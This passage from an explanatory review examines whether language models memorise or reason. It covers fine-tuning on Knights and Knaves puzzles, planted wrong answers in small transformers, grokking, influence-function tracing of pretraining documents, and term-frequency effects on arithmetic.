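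The comparison with new puzzles supports the view that much of this was memorisation. With five or eight people, fine-tuned models that had solved the original puzzle were more likely to solve an altered version if the original was new to them than if they had trained on it. A model can solve a training puzzle by recall alone, but it usually needs a method to solve a new puzzle with many people, and that method will often work on the altered version too. With three people, the success rates on altered puzzles were about the same in both cases.

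The most damaging alteration swapped the words "knight" and "knave" throughout, including in the rules, so that knaves told the truth and knights lied. This left the logic unchanged and only swapped the labels in the correct answer, but the models solved almost none of these puzzles. For Llama3-8B, LiMem was about 80%.

Random guessing would solve one in eight three-person puzzles, so a score near zero suggests a systematic error. Xie and colleagues think the models may have ignored the new rule because they associate knights with honesty. If so, the models were relying on the usual meaning of "knight" rather than on stored answers. The test cannot distinguish between these explanations, because a model that repeated its stored answer would also get every person wrong. The researchers consider this alteration somewhat adversarial and base their main conclusions on the others.

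### What the models learned

The same fine-tuning made the models much better at puzzles they had never seen. The table gives GPT-4o-mini's accuracy on new puzzles before fine-tuning and after four kinds of training. An answer counts as correct only if it correctly identifies every person as a knight or a knave.

| People in the new puzzle | Before fine-tuning | 1,000 three-person puzzles, answers only | 1,000 five-person puzzles, answers only | 10,000 eight-person puzzles, answers only | 10,000 eight-person puzzles, with steps |
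|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 63% | 95% | 88% | 88% | 12% |
| 3 | 42% | 77% | 77% | 92% | 78% |
| 5 | 17% | 46% | 57% | 86% | 98% |
| 8 | 1% | 16% | 27% | 52% | 84% |

Training on three-person puzzles raised accuracy on eight-person puzzles from 1% to 16%, while random guessing would give about 0.4%. Stored answers to three-person puzzles cannot explain this gain, and 10,000 stored answers would cover almost none of the possible eight-person puzzles. These results do not fit the strict form of the substitution account, in which a model does little better than guessing on unfamiliar problems.

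The gains from training on answers alone are more surprising, because these copies had never seen a worked solution and learned to give their conclusions straight away. They must have worked out most of the answer internally, although they listed the roles one person at a time, so each role could build on the ones already written.

However, the models did not learn a fully general method. After training on 10,000 eight-person puzzles with steps, GPT-4o-mini solved 84% of new eight-person puzzles but only 12% of two-person ones, which a person who could solve the larger puzzles would find easy. On some of the small puzzles, the model got stuck in a loop, repeating the same assumptions without reaching a conclusion.

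Xie and colleagues suggest that the models may have learned "shortcut rules" that solve only some puzzles. The example with Oliver and Jacob contains one possible shortcut. Whenever one person says that another is of the same kind as himself, the other must be a knight. A model could learn this pattern without learning how to test assumptions in general. The rule is logically valid and works on new puzzles, so using it is a narrow form of reasoning. Gabay, Stanovsky and Peterfreund (2026), in *Beyond Memorization*, argue that a choice between memorisation and reasoning is too coarse for newer models. They treat memorisation as the extreme case of reasoning by familiar templates.

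Results were similar for Zebra puzzles, in which the solver uses clues to match houses with attributes such as their owners' nationalities and pets. A fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B solved many training puzzles but often failed when the researchers swapped two values and updated the clues. It also improved on new puzzles.

### Consistency, internal activity and wrong answers

Three further results bear on whether the models had learned to reason. First, inconsistency on the training puzzles fell during fine-tuning even as LiMem rose. To see how both can happen, suppose a model early in training solves 20 of 100 puzzles, and still solves 4 of those after they are altered. Its inconsistency is 80% and its LiMem is 0.16. Later it solves 90, and still solves 40 of those after alteration. Its inconsistency is now 56%, but its LiMem is 0.50. The number of puzzles it can solve only in their original form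 has risen from 16 to 50, while the number it can solve in both forms has risen from 4 to 40.

The example also shows why a rise in LiMem is weak evidence of a link between memorisation and reasoning. LiMem can never exceed accuracy, so it must start low if the model solves few puzzles at first. As accuracy grows, LiMem will grow too unless the model can still solve nearly every newly solved puzzle after it is altered.

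Xie and colleagues also tested whether copies of Llama3-8B fine-tuned only on answers represented the solutions internally. They gave each copy a new puzzle followed by a claim about one person, such as "Oliver is a knight". Half of these claims were true. They then trained a probe, a simple classifier, on the activity in each of the model's 32 layers to distinguish true claims from false ones. Averaged over the fine-tuned copies, the probe's accuracy was 57–65% in the first layer and peaked at 95–97% around layer 14. It reached 85% by layer 9 for two-person puzzles but only by layer 11 for eight-person puzzles, as one would expect if larger puzzles needed more computation. In the model without fine-tuning, accuracy was mostly below 90%.

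The probe's peak accuracy probably overstates how much information the model encoded, because the researchers tested the probe on the same 400 claims they had used to fit it. A probe that reads thousands of numbers can fit 400 examples partly by chance. The comparison with the original model is more useful because the same bias applies to both. Even so, a probe can detect information that the model does not use when it answers.

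In the third experiment, Xie and colleagues trained Llama3-8B only on wrong answers. They made each answer wrong by reversing the roles of a random number of people, at least one per puzzle. The model still improved on new puzzles, including puzzles of other sizes. They argue that memorisation could not explain the gain, since every answer the model had stored was wrong, and suggest that it may have learned from the roles that were still correct.

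That explanation has a problem. If the number of reversed roles is equally likely to be anything from 1 to n, the expected share of correct roles is (n − 1)/(2n), which is 40% for five people and 25% for two. The roles were therefore wrong more often than right, and someone who learned to predict them would do worse on each person than by tossing a coin.

Some of the gain may have come from learning how to answer. The main result used a prompt with one solved example. With this prompt, the original Llama3-8B solved almost no puzzles of any size, even though guessing would solve a quarter of the two-person ones. Without the example, it solved 28% of the two-person puzzles. The model therefore had some ability that it didn't show when given the example, and training on answers of any kind could have helped it respond properly.

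GPT-4o-mini, which could already answer in the right format, did not improve when it was fine-tuned on five-person puzzles with only wrong answers, and it got worse on smaller puzzles. It did improve when at most half of the answers were wrong. The model could therefore improve despite many errors in its training data, but it seems to have needed some fully correct answers.

Errors in the worked steps harmed performance less. GPT-4o-mini still improved when every chain of thought in its training data contained a step from another puzzle, or had its steps in random order, as long as the final answers were right. It learned more slowly and performed worse than with correct steps, especially when the order was random, but it evidently learned a good deal from the answers alone.

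### Which puzzles the models recalled

If a model recalls some puzzles and works out others, the two groups may differ in some way. To look for a difference, Xie and colleagues took the training puzzles that a model had solved and labelled each one by whether the model still solved it after it was altered. They treated success on the altered version as a sign of reasoning and failure as a sign of memorisation. They then trained a classifier on four-fifths of the puzzles to predict the label and tested it on the rest.

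They scored the classifier by AUC, the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen puzzle from one group above a randomly chosen puzzle from the other; 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For three-person puzzles, a classifier that used only word counts, text length and similar features reached 0.627 for Llama3-8B and 0.629 for GPT-4o-mini when the models had trained on answers alone, and 0.787 for GPT-4o-mini trained with steps. A classifier that read Llama3-8B's internal activity did slightly better than the text-based one, at 0.70, and the fine-tuned model's activity was more informative than the original's.

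Xie and colleagues infer that fine-tuning probably shapes which puzzles a model recalls and which it reasons about. This gives the separation account only limited support. Puzzle length was one of the features that helped the classifier, and longer puzzles may be harder, so that a model with an imperfect method solves the original but fails the altered version. The classifier would then be predicting difficulty rather than whether the model recalls or reasons. The labels are also noisy, since a lucky guess on one altered puzzle counts as reasoning.

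### Whether memorising caused the learning

Memorisation and reasoning rose together as the models trained, but this does not establish that one caused the other, because more training could have increased each separately. One version of the foundation account holds that reasoning grew out of memorised puzzles. To show this, an experiment would have to change how much a model memorises while keeping the amount of training the same.

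One copy of Llama3-8B trained 20 times on the same 1,000 eight-person puzzles, and another trained twice on 10,000, so each saw 20,000 examples. Repetition should favour memorising particular puzzles. The first copy solved only 9% of new eight-person puzzles, while the second solved 45%. On three-person puzzles, the figures were 35% and 74%. In this rough comparison, variety seems to have mattered far more than repetition.

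Repeating the same training examples more often can also make a model generalise worse. As the second copy continued training on its 10,000 puzzles, its accuracy on two-person puzzles fell from 75% after two passes to 47% after five, 1% after ten and zero after 20. On eight-person puzzles it fell from 45% to 35%. Xie and colleagues suggest that the model may have overfitted to the larger puzzles.

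Reinforcement learning can separate memorisation from reasoning more clearly. For *Logic-RL*, a different group (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 puzzles, each with three to seven people. The model wrote out its own reasoning and received rewards for correct answers in the right format. Its accuracy on eight-person puzzles, which this training did not include, rose from 1% to 67%, and its responses grew from about 500 tokens to 2,000.

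For comparison, *Logic-RL* fine-tuned the same starting model on correct solutions that the model had written itself. LiMem on the training puzzles rose quickly, while accuracy on new puzzles improved only slightly. With reinforcement learning, accuracy on new puzzles rose much further, and LiMem barely increased or even fell. A model can therefore get much better at these puzzles without memorising many more of them, as measured by LiMem. This counts against the idea that a model must memorise the training puzzles to solve new ones. The result doesn't show whether the model drew on material it had memorised before this training, such as the meanings of "and" and "if", or worked examples of logic.

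The model's scores on two sets of competition mathematics problems also rose, by 125% and 38% relative to its earlier scores. Xie, Gao and colleagues take this as a sign of general reasoning skills. But the problems dated from 2021 to 2024, and Wu and colleagues found that a related Qwen2.5 model could reproduce many published mathematics problems from memory, so the gain may partly reflect better recall.

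### Scores of reasoning models

Models that write a long chain of thought before answering do far better on these puzzles than the models Xie, Huang and colleagues used did before fine-tuning. In the *Logic-RL* tests, OpenAI's o3-mini, at its highest reasoning setting, solved 99% of two-person puzzles and 83% of eight-person ones. DeepSeek-R1 solved 91% and 83%. The results for OpenAI's o1 conflict. *Logic-RL* reports 20% on eight-person puzzles, while Xie, Huang and colleagues report 86%, and 67% on puzzles with 18 people. Differences in model version, prompt or scoring might explain the gap.

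All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the best models of late 2026 are much stronger. Researchers still use the puzzles to train and study models. *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training* (2026) adopted them because they are unlikely to be in pretraining data and their difficulty is easy to control. The first reason may weaken, because Xie, Huang and colleagues released their puzzles publicly and developers could train new models on them. But there are so many possible eight-person puzzles that a model could not score well on new ones just by storing answers.

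## Wrong answers planted in the training data

Researchers can tell recall from calculation by planting a wrong answer in the training data. If a model trained on "42 + 58 = 137" answers 137, it must have memorised the answer, because addition gives 100. Du and colleagues use this example and ask how a model that has memorised such an error can still correctly add 87 and 19, a sum it has never seen.

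Xie, Huang and colleagues planted wrong answers to Knights and Knaves puzzles to see how much a model could learn despite them. Du and colleagues examined how their models store the errors internally. Their results are the main evidence for the reverse account, that recall can rely on reasoning.

### Why a learner may have to memorise

Feldman (2019) argued in *Does Learning Require Memorization?* that a learner facing many rare cases has to memorise individual examples, sometimes including wrong ones, to be as accurate as possible.

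Suppose a learner must say whether nouns are masculine or feminine, in a language where a noun's form gives no clue. Half of the nouns in any text come from 500 fairly rare words, each making up one noun in 1,000. The other half come from 500,000 very rare words, each making up one noun in a million. The learner sees a sample of 1,000 nouns with their genders. On average, about 184 of the fairly rare words and 500 of the very rare ones appear in the sample exactly once.

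Those 184 words will make up 18.4% of the nouns the learner meets later. If it guessed their genders, it would get half wrong, so memorising them raises its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points. Memorising the 500 very rare words adds only about 0.025 points. But the learner cannot tell from a single occurrence which group a word belongs to, so it has to memorise all 684 to gain the 9.2 points.

Feldman also calculates the added error for a more realistic distribution, in which the second most common item is half as frequent as the first, the third a third as frequent, and so on. With 50,000 items and 50,000 training examples, about 17% of the examples are the only example of their item. A learner that does not fit these examples has an error rate about 7 percentage points above the lowest achievable rate. That lowest rate is about 15% when there are ten equally common answers.

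The argument also applies to some wrong labels. If a textbook misprints the gender of a noun that the learner sees only once, the printed gender is still the learner's best guess. In later work on image collections, Feldman and Chiyuan Zhang found that removing memorised examples from the training data significantly lowered accuracy. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare examples can also help a model handle new combinations of features.

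This supports the foundation account for rare cases that no rule covers. Addition is different, because a model can infer the right answer from thousands of other sums. Feldman notes that memorising a wrong label in such cases is unnecessary and can do harm. His argument may explain why training methods that work well on real data also cause models to memorise errors, but it doesn't explain how one network can hold both a false sum and the rule that contradicts it.

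### The true sum comes first

Du and colleagues trained small transformers, the type of network used in most language models, from scratch, so the models had no earlier knowledge of arithmetic. The addition model had four layers and trained on 40,000 sums of two numbers between 1000 and 4999, and 2,000 of these sums (5%) had wrong answers. Every digit of a wrong answer differed from the corresponding digit of the true sum, so the model could not produce any of those digits by adding correctly. For example, one item gave 3012 + 2473 as 7143, when the true sum is 5485.

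A second model, with eight layers, learned about invented people from 4,000 sentences and 6,400 two-hop questions like the one about the crush of Adam's mentor. Again, about 5% of the training answers were wrong.

By step 4,000 of training, the addition model gave the true answer to nearly all the items with planted errors, although it had never been trained on those answers. After step 5,000 it began to switch to the planted answers. When training ended at step 12,000, it reproduced the planted answers almost perfectly and also solved nearly all new sums. The two-hop model went through the same stages in the same order, though it never gave the true answer to all of the questions with planted errors.

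These results are for the first digit of the answer, which in the example is 5 for the true sum and 7 for the planted one. The rest of the answer largely depends on that digit. When the researchers supplied the correct first digit, the fully trained model completed the true sum almost perfectly.

To check whether the trained model still worked out the true sum before giving the planted answer, Du and colleagues used the logit lens, which converts the activity in an earlier layer into probabilities for the next token. The model normally does this only after its last layer. In the second-to-last layer, the method gave the true first digit for about 50% of the corrupted sums and the planted digit for about 10%, which is no better than guessing. In the last layer, the figures were about 0% and 100%. The model therefore seems to compute the true first digit for many of these sums and then replace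 it.

In the two-hop model, a probe of layer 5 identified the true answer to more than 30% of the corrupted questions, compared with 5% by chance. Probes are less convincing evidence than the logit lens, because they are trained and may learn part of the task. Du and colleagues point out that a probe could get the first digit right in half of all sums just by memorising which leading digits go together.

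### How recall depends on the calculation

Du and colleagues then compared the parts of the network, called circuits, that carry out the two tasks. They estimated how much each connection contributed to the answer and kept only those needed to preserve most of the effect, up to 99%. The circuit for answering new questions often lay entirely inside the circuit for recalling planted answers.

This overlap is only weak evidence that recall depends on reasoning. In the addition model, the recall circuit included a very large share of all the connections, so it would contain most of any smaller circuit. Two processes can also share connections without using the same intermediate results.

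Erasing the mentor is a better test because it removes an intermediate result that recall does not need. The researchers removed the directions in the model's activity that a probe could use to identify the mentor, until the probe was right less than 10% of the time. This made the model give planted answers a much lower probability, especially when the directions were erased in layer 2. It harmed the model's answers to new questions even more.

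Recall probably uses the mentor as one cue among several. Du and colleagues found that several parts of the question and the intermediate results each contribute to recall, which they call distributed encoding. If the model stored planted answers in something like a look-up table, losing any part of the key should make retrieval fail. They tested this by disabling attention heads, the components that carry information from one token to another. In the two-hop model, disabling the most important heads severely damaged the answers to new questions but harmed recall less.

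In the addition model, some heads read the thousands digits (3 and 2 in 3012 + 2473) and others read the hundreds digits (0 and 4). Disabling the heads for the thousands digits greatly impaired the calculation of the first digit and impaired recall less. Disabling the heads for the hundreds digits impaired recall about as much but hardly affected the calculation. It makes sense that recall also depends on the hundreds digits, because roughly 2,500 of the 40,000 training sums have 3 and 2 as their thousands digits, and the model needs the other digits to recognise the sum with the planted answer.

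The researchers also traced the storage of some errors to individual neurons. Part of the model's arithmetic relies on neurons that respond to particular ranges of numbers. One neuron was strongly active for sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. One planted error was 3536 + 4028 = 6108, whose true sum, 7564, falls in the second range. After the model memorised this error, the neuron's activity for the item fell from 2.07 to 0.18. Its pattern of response to other sums stayed much the same but became noisier.

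Du and colleagues call these local exceptions "outlier heuristics". To test their importance, they replaced the neurons' activity in the higher layers with activity from an earlier version of the model, saved before it had memorised the errors. Recall of the planted answers dropped sharply, while performance on new sums changed only slightly. This helps explain why the errors do so little harm. Training stores each error by changing how shared neurons respond to a particular sum, and leaves their response to most other sums intact.

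### Accuracy before memorisation

Before the addition model began to memorise the errors, it gave the true answers to the corrupted sums at nearly the same rate as it answered new sums correctly. In *What Do Learning Dynamics Reveal About Generalization in LLM Reasoning?*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2024) had found a similar pattern in much larger models trained on correct solutions.

Kang and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3 8B and Gemma2 9B on two sets of mathematics problems with worked solutions, GSM8K (school word problems) and the harder MATH. In one problem, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, for a total of 72. A model can reach 72 in its own words or by copying the solution from the training data. Kang and colleagues count a solution as memorised when its perplexity, a measure of how unlikely the text is under the model, falls below a threshold. A problem's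 pre-memorisation accuracy is roughly the highest share of correct answers the model reaches on it before memorising the solution.

Suppose a model solves one training problem in 80% of attempts before memorising its solution, and another in 10%. By the end of training, it gets both right every time by copying the memorised solutions. Its training accuracy is 100%, but its average pre-memorisation accuracy is 45%.

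Kang and colleagues found that this average closely predicted accuracy on test problems. Across training runs with different settings, it accounted for 94% of the variation in test accuracy for Llama on GSM8K and 95% on MATH. For Gemma, the figures were 97% and 88%. Final training accuracy predicted test accuracy poorly, since several models had nearly perfect training scores but very different test scores.

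The researchers chose the memorisation threshold that best predicted test accuracy, which makes the fit look better. But a threshold chosen from only one to three training runs also worked well on the others.

Pre-memorisation accuracy also indicated which training problems a model could solve without copying. The researchers made the model start its answer with "First" or "We know that" to force it away from the memorised wording. Accuracy fell much further on problems with low pre-memorisation accuracy. When the researchers added rephrased versions of these problems to the training data, the models needed only half to two-thirds as much data to reach the same test accuracy as when the researchers chose problems at random.

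These results give the reverse account mixed support. On many problems, the models reached the answer in their own way before they memorised the training solution, much as the addition model gave the true sum first. On others, they went directly from wrong answers to copying the training solution. A model can therefore memorise the solution to a problem it has never solved, although it may still store that solution using some of the skills it uses to solve problems.

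### Networks that store errors separately

The way other networks store planted errors fits the separation account better. In *To grok or not to grok*, Doshi, Das and colleagues (2023) trained a network with one hidden layer on modular addition, replacing 35% of the training answers with random ones. The network memorised the errors and still solved nearly all new sums. The weights of some neurons rose and fell in regular waves, which is how such networks carry out the rule, while other neurons had irregular weights.

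Removing the irregular neurons reduced recall of the wrong answers, but accuracy on new sums stayed high. Removing the regular neurons had the opposite effect. The second result differs from that of Du and colleagues, who found that erasing the mentor damaged recall as well as reasoning.

The depth of the networks may explain the difference. In a network with a single hidden layer, every neuron receives the two numbers directly, so recall cannot build on results from an earlier layer. The later layers of the models that Du and colleagues used can reuse such results.

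When there were very few training examples or very many wrong answers, the networks in the study by Doshi and colleagues memorised all their training data but did no better than guessing on new sums. Memorisation therefore does not always depend on a working general rule, though it may in networks that have already learned one when they store the wrong answers.

Liu and Lu (2026), in *Unveiling Memorization–Generalization Coexistence*, found the rule and the memorised errors harder to separate in similar networks with a different type of neuron. Removing the neurons that seemed to store errors gave only a limited improvement in accuracy on new sums. Keeping only the strongest wave in each neuron's weights worked much better, bringing accuracy on new sums close to 100% even when 80% of the training answers were wrong and the unfiltered network did badly. As in the models that Du and colleagues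 studied, the network had learned the rule, but the memorised errors kept it from showing in the network's answers.

Early in training, however, the networks in Liu and Lu's study learned the wrong answers somewhat faster than the right ones. Memorisation also comes first in grokking, as Power, Burda and colleagues reported in *Grokking* (2022). Du and colleagues acknowledge that generalisation does not always precede memorisation. Their evidence for the reverse account comes mainly from the erasure experiment, which does not depend on the order of learning.

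### Larger models, more errors and other kinds of memory

The main models in the study by Du and colleagues were tiny, with embeddings of 256 numbers, about a fiftieth as many as in GPT-3. The researchers also trained a network with the design of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has about half a billion weights. They saw true sums in its earlier layers and planted ones in its later layers, but they report only the logit lens result for this network, so it is less certain that its recall depends on the calculation. All the models were trained from scratch and answered without writing any steps. A pretrained model that can already add, or one that writes a chain of thought, might store errors differently.

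The share of wrong answers was also low. Du and colleagues found similar results with 2%, 5% and 10%, but note that generalisation eventually collapses as the share grows. In *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026) trained image classifiers after randomising 20% to 100% of the labels. Unless all the labels were random, accuracy on new images rose early in training and then fell as the networks memorised the wrong labels. In most cases, probes of the inner layers stayed more accurate than the networks' own answers. Memorising many errors can thus damage a network's output even when its inner layers keep some ability to generalise.

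According to *Shape of Thought* (2025), Havrilla and Iyer found that language models tolerate many isolated mistakes in their training solutions, such as single miscalculations, but are highly sensitive to even a few logical errors that corrupt every later step. A planted wrong sum is an isolated mistake, so it may be unusually harmless.

A planted wrong answer is also unusual to memorise, because the model has a rule that gives a different answer. No rule gives a stranger's birthday or phone number, so a model can't calculate the correct one before recalling it.

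Memorised text is a less clear case, because some of it is predictable. Huang, Yang and Potts (2024), in *Demystifying Verbatim Memorization in Large Language Models*, inserted new passages into the training data of Pythia, a family of open language models. They compared each model with one trained the same way but without those passages. Models that had trained for longer beforehand, and so were better at predicting text, memorised longer stretches. Models usually memorised less of a passage when its tokens were in random order.

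The researchers replaced some of the twins' internal activity with activity from the model that had seen the passage. This could make a twin produce the next memorised token. In most layers, more than half of the successful replacements still worked when the twin processed the transplanted activity with its own components, which had never learned the passage. But the method produced only one or two tokens at a time, and the twin already predicted about a quarter of the memorised tokens without any replacement.

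Huang and colleagues conclude that verbatim recitation draws on a model's general language abilities. This extends part of the reverse account to text, since recall again depends on more general abilities. However, those abilities include completing a grammatical pattern, such as closing a bracket, which is much simpler than working out who Adam's mentor is. The finding therefore only weakly supports the claim that recalling text depends on reasoning.

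## Tracing answers back to the pretraining documents

Researchers can plant errors only in models they train themselves. For an existing large model, they can instead estimate which training documents made a particular answer more likely. If the model recalls its answers, the documents that contain those answers should have the most influence. If it applies a method, the most influential documents should describe or demonstrate that method, and the same documents should influence its answers to many problems of the same type.

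### How influence functions work

Retraining the model without a document would show directly how the answer changes, but, as *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) points out, this usually takes far too much computation. Influence functions, a technique from the statistics of the 1970s, estimate the change from a single trained model. They calculate how the weights would shift if one document counted slightly more or less in training, and how that shift would affect the answer. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, give this formula:

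influence of document z on answer a = ∇L(a)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

- ∇L(z) is the gradient of the document's loss. The loss is low when the model gives the text a high probability, and the gradient lists how fast the loss would change if each weight increased.
- ∇L(a) is the same list for the answer.
- H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights move away from their trained values.

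A positive result means that giving the document more weight in training would make the answer more likely.

Suppose a model had only one weight, with a gradient of −2 for the document and −3 for the answer, and a Hessian of 4. The influence is (−3 × −2) / 4 = 1.5. If the document counted 0.01 more in training, the weight would rise by 0.01 × 2/4 = 0.005, and the answer's loss would fall by 0.005 × 3 = 0.015. With a Hessian of 40, the weight would move only a tenth as far, because moving it would do more harm to predictions on the rest of the data.

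For a model with 7 billion weights, the Hessian has about 4.9 × 10¹⁹ entries and is far too large to store or invert, so researchers approximate it. A common method, EK-FAC, treats the layers as independent and describes each one with much smaller tables. The formula also assumes that training has reached a minimum of the loss, but developers usually stop earlier, so even an exact calculation might differ from the result of retraining.

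### Documents that contain the answer

*Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Ruis, Mozes and colleagues, 2024) applied this method to two of Cohere's Command R models, with 7 and 35 billion weights. Ranking every training document for one question would take about as much computation as pretraining the model, so the researchers sampled 5 million documents, with about 2.5 billion tokens in total.

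Each model answered 40 factual questions and 40 mathematics problems. Both models calculated the slope of a line through two points. The smaller model also did two-step arithmetic, such as (7 − 4) × 7, and the larger one solved equations such as 5x + 21 = 91. The influence scores covered the steps the models wrote out as well as their final answers.

For each question, the researchers searched the 500 most influential documents, the top 0.01%, for the answer. They found it for 55% of the 7B model's factual questions and 30% of the more obscure ones given to the 35B model. When the 7B model named the world's tallest mountain, documents with the answer ranked first, fourth, sixth and seventh. For the mathematics problems, the researchers found the answer only twice for the 7B model and never for the 35B model. Both times, the answers to the two steps were in separate documents.

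Some of this contrast arises because the sample contained few full answers to the mathematics problems. In a random part of the sample, the researchers found a full answer outside the top 500 for only one of the 20 arithmetic problems. Answers to single steps, such as 5 + 4 = 9, were more common.

A fairer comparison takes only the documents in which the researchers found an answer and counts how many were highly influential. For the 7B model, 35 of the 73 documents with a factual answer ranked in the top 0.02%, compared with 9 of the 43 that answered a step in a mathematics problem. For the 35B model, the figures were 15 of 17 and 4 of 7. Documents with factual answers were still more often highly influential, but the gap is smaller, and the 35B mathematics figure is based on only seven documents.

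A document that contains the answer to a step may also be influential for another reason. One worksheet on the order of operations contained 5 − 3 = 2, which is a step in (5 − 3) × 12, and it ranked second for that problem. But it was among the top ten documents for 11 of the 20 arithmetic problems. It is very unlikely to have contained answers for all 11, so the model had probably learned something about the method from it.

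### Documents that show the method

To test whether the same documents influenced different problems, Ruis and colleagues compared the scores of all 5 million documents for every pair of questions. For the 7B model, the average correlation was 0.32 between two slope problems and 0.06 between two factual questions, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also wrote control questions that looked like the problems but stated the answer, such as "The slope of the line is -22. What is the slope of the line?" The correlation between this question and the real slope problems averaged 0.05.

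Similar wording or layout explains some of the correlation. Two factual questions, about the symbol for gold and the name for a housefly's larva, had a correlation of 0.63, apparently because both answers were short and ended with a word in quotation marks. The correlation was 0.89 for two slope problems where the 35B model's solutions differed only in their numbers, and 0.55 for two of the 7B model's solutions that used the same formula but different line breaks.

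To allow for this, Ruis and colleagues counted the pairs of problems of each type that correlated more strongly with each other than any problem of that type did with a question that needed no reasoning. For the 35B model, 138 of the 190 pairs of slope problems passed this test, but only 34 of the 190 pairs of equations did. They conclude that superficial similarities explain most of the correlation between the equations. The evidence for a shared procedure is therefore much stronger for slopes than for equations.

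The contents of the documents support it too. The slope of a line through (x₁, y₁) and (x₂, y₂) is (y₂ − y₁) / (x₂ − x₁). The top 100 documents included this calculation, as a formula or as code, for 16 of the 20 slope problems with the 7B model and for all 20 with the 35B model. One such document was a short JavaScript function for finding the equation of a line.

Code was over-represented among the influential documents for mathematics problems in general. Documents from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that the researchers count as a source of code, were about ten times as common near the top of the rankings as in the training data. Other code was about twice as common. But code was also over-represented among the documents that made the solutions less likely, and among the influential documents for the control questions, which weakens the evidence that code teaches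 reasoning.

### Evidence for both sides

The documents that most influenced the models' answers to the mathematics problems rarely contained those answers, and often showed how to solve the same kind of problem with other numbers. This is evidence against the idea that the models recalled the answers. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models combine procedures learned from many documents, which is unlike retrieval.

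A defender of the substitution account can cite the same results. The models had seen the slope formula many times, in prose and in code, and could have used it as a memorised solution template. None of the 60 problems required a method absent from the training data, so the study cannot show whether the models could have devised one themselves.

The procedures also seem to have been narrow. Documents that influenced slope problems did not tend to influence arithmetic problems, even though finding a slope involves subtraction and division. If the models had used a single general arithmetic skill, one might expect more overlap.

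The disagreement is partly about what to call a memorised method. Applying the slope formula counts as reasoning here because the formula works for any two points. The results fit the foundation account best, because the models appear to reason with methods they learned from documents. Ruis and colleagues claim only that models can in principle reason this way, and they accept that a model may still retrieve an answer that occurs often enough in its training data.

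### How far to trust the estimates

The sample may have missed the documents that mattered most. If the models had learned to solve these problems from a few rare documents, a random sample would probably contain none of them, and the top-ranked documents would be relatively unimportant. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the top documents were clearly relevant and small subtractions and multiplications are common in any large collection of text. Their argument is convincing for simple arithmetic, but it might not hold for harder problems whose solutions are rare.

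The scores also estimate a document's effect on how likely the model was to produce its solution, not on whether the solution was correct. To test the link with accuracy, the researchers fine-tuned another 7B model on 8,000 reading questions, many involving counting or arithmetic. When they repeated the fine-tuning without the 2,000 most influential examples, accuracy was 38%, compared with 57% after removing 2,000 at random. The scores therefore identified examples that affected accuracy, but the test used fine-tuning data, which is far smaller than pretraining data.

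Another reason for caution is that a document's influence on one of the two models barely predicted its influence on the other. Across the 36 questions they shared, the correlation averaged only 0.02. For the capital of Belgium, both models wrote exactly the same answer, but the correlation was still just 0.19. Ruis and colleagues suggest that the larger model relies on very different documents. Noise in the estimates could also lower the correlations, though noise alone would not produce high correlations between slope problems within one model.

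Sindlinger and colleagues tested influence functions on abilities for which they knew the source in the training data. They trained small models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained others without the sentences that contained a certain fact or kind of grammar. When only the models trained with those sentences learned the fact or grammar, the researchers checked whether the influence scores picked out the removed sentences. For one kind of grammar, up to 86% of the ten highest-ranked sentences contained it. For facts, the best result was 35%.

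Many of the other highly ranked sentences were related to the fact without stating it. In a model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the top ten sentences mentioned only one of the two names in a fact, such as Paris but not France, and 19% mentioned both. This complicates the comparison between facts and reasoning. If influence functions often miss the documents that state a fact, or if models partly learn facts from documents that don't state them, then an answer's absence from the top documents is weak evidence that a model did not recall it.

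However, Ruis and colleagues used the same method for both kinds of question, so a general weakness of the method would not explain why factual answers ranked higher. The models Sindlinger and colleagues trained were also much smaller, and the tests did not cover reasoning.

*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates corresponded only weakly to what happened when researchers removed or reweighted a language model's training examples. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) cautions that using only one kind of method can give an incomplete picture of which data mattered.

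### Common numbers and common phrases

A simpler approach is to count how often the parts of a problem occur in the training data. If a model has learned to multiply, it should be about as accurate with 23 as with 24, even if 24 is more common in print. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022), in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, tested this on GPT-J-6B, an open model whose training data is public. The model was over 20 percentage points more accurate when multiplying by 24 than by 23.

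The researchers then compared the most frequent tenth of the numbers with the least frequent tenth. The table gives GPT-J's accuracy on three tasks when the prompt contained two or eight solved examples. They ranked arithmetic problems by how common the first number was, and decade-to-year conversions by how often the number occurred near the word "decade".

| Task | Solved examples | Overall accuracy | Gap between common and rare |
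|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplication | 2 | 35.9% | 77.6 points |
| Multiplication | 8 | 42.9% | 74.6 points |
| Addition | 2 | 88.2% | 16.8 points |
| Addition | 8 | 89.6% | 16.3 points |
| Decades to years | 2 | 76.5% | 38.8 points |
| Decades to years | 8 | 99.6% | 0 points |

The large gap for multiplication fits the substitution account, because a model is more likely to have memorised products of common numbers. But common numbers also tend to be small or round, which makes them easier to multiply. Razeghi and colleagues say they are not making a causal claim and that other factors may explain part of the gap.

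A model could also have a general method that works badly with some numbers because it has learned poor embeddings for them. Frequency would then affect its accuracy even if it recalled no answers. Even the less common numbers occurred millions of times, so they were not rare. Converting decades to years only requires adding a zero, and frequency made no difference once the model had picked up this rule from the examples.

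Wang, Antoniades and colleagues (2024), in *Generalization v.s. Memorization*, extended the counting to phrases. They matched phrases in questions with related phrases in the answers, then counted how often each pair occurred in the same training document. If a question's phrase occurs in 1,000 documents and the answer's phrase is in 200 of those, the pair's probability in the data is 200/1,000 = 0.2. Their measure, "distributional memorisation", is the rank correlation between these probabilities and the model's. A high value means that the model tends to assign higher probabilities to pairs that have higher probabilities in its training data.

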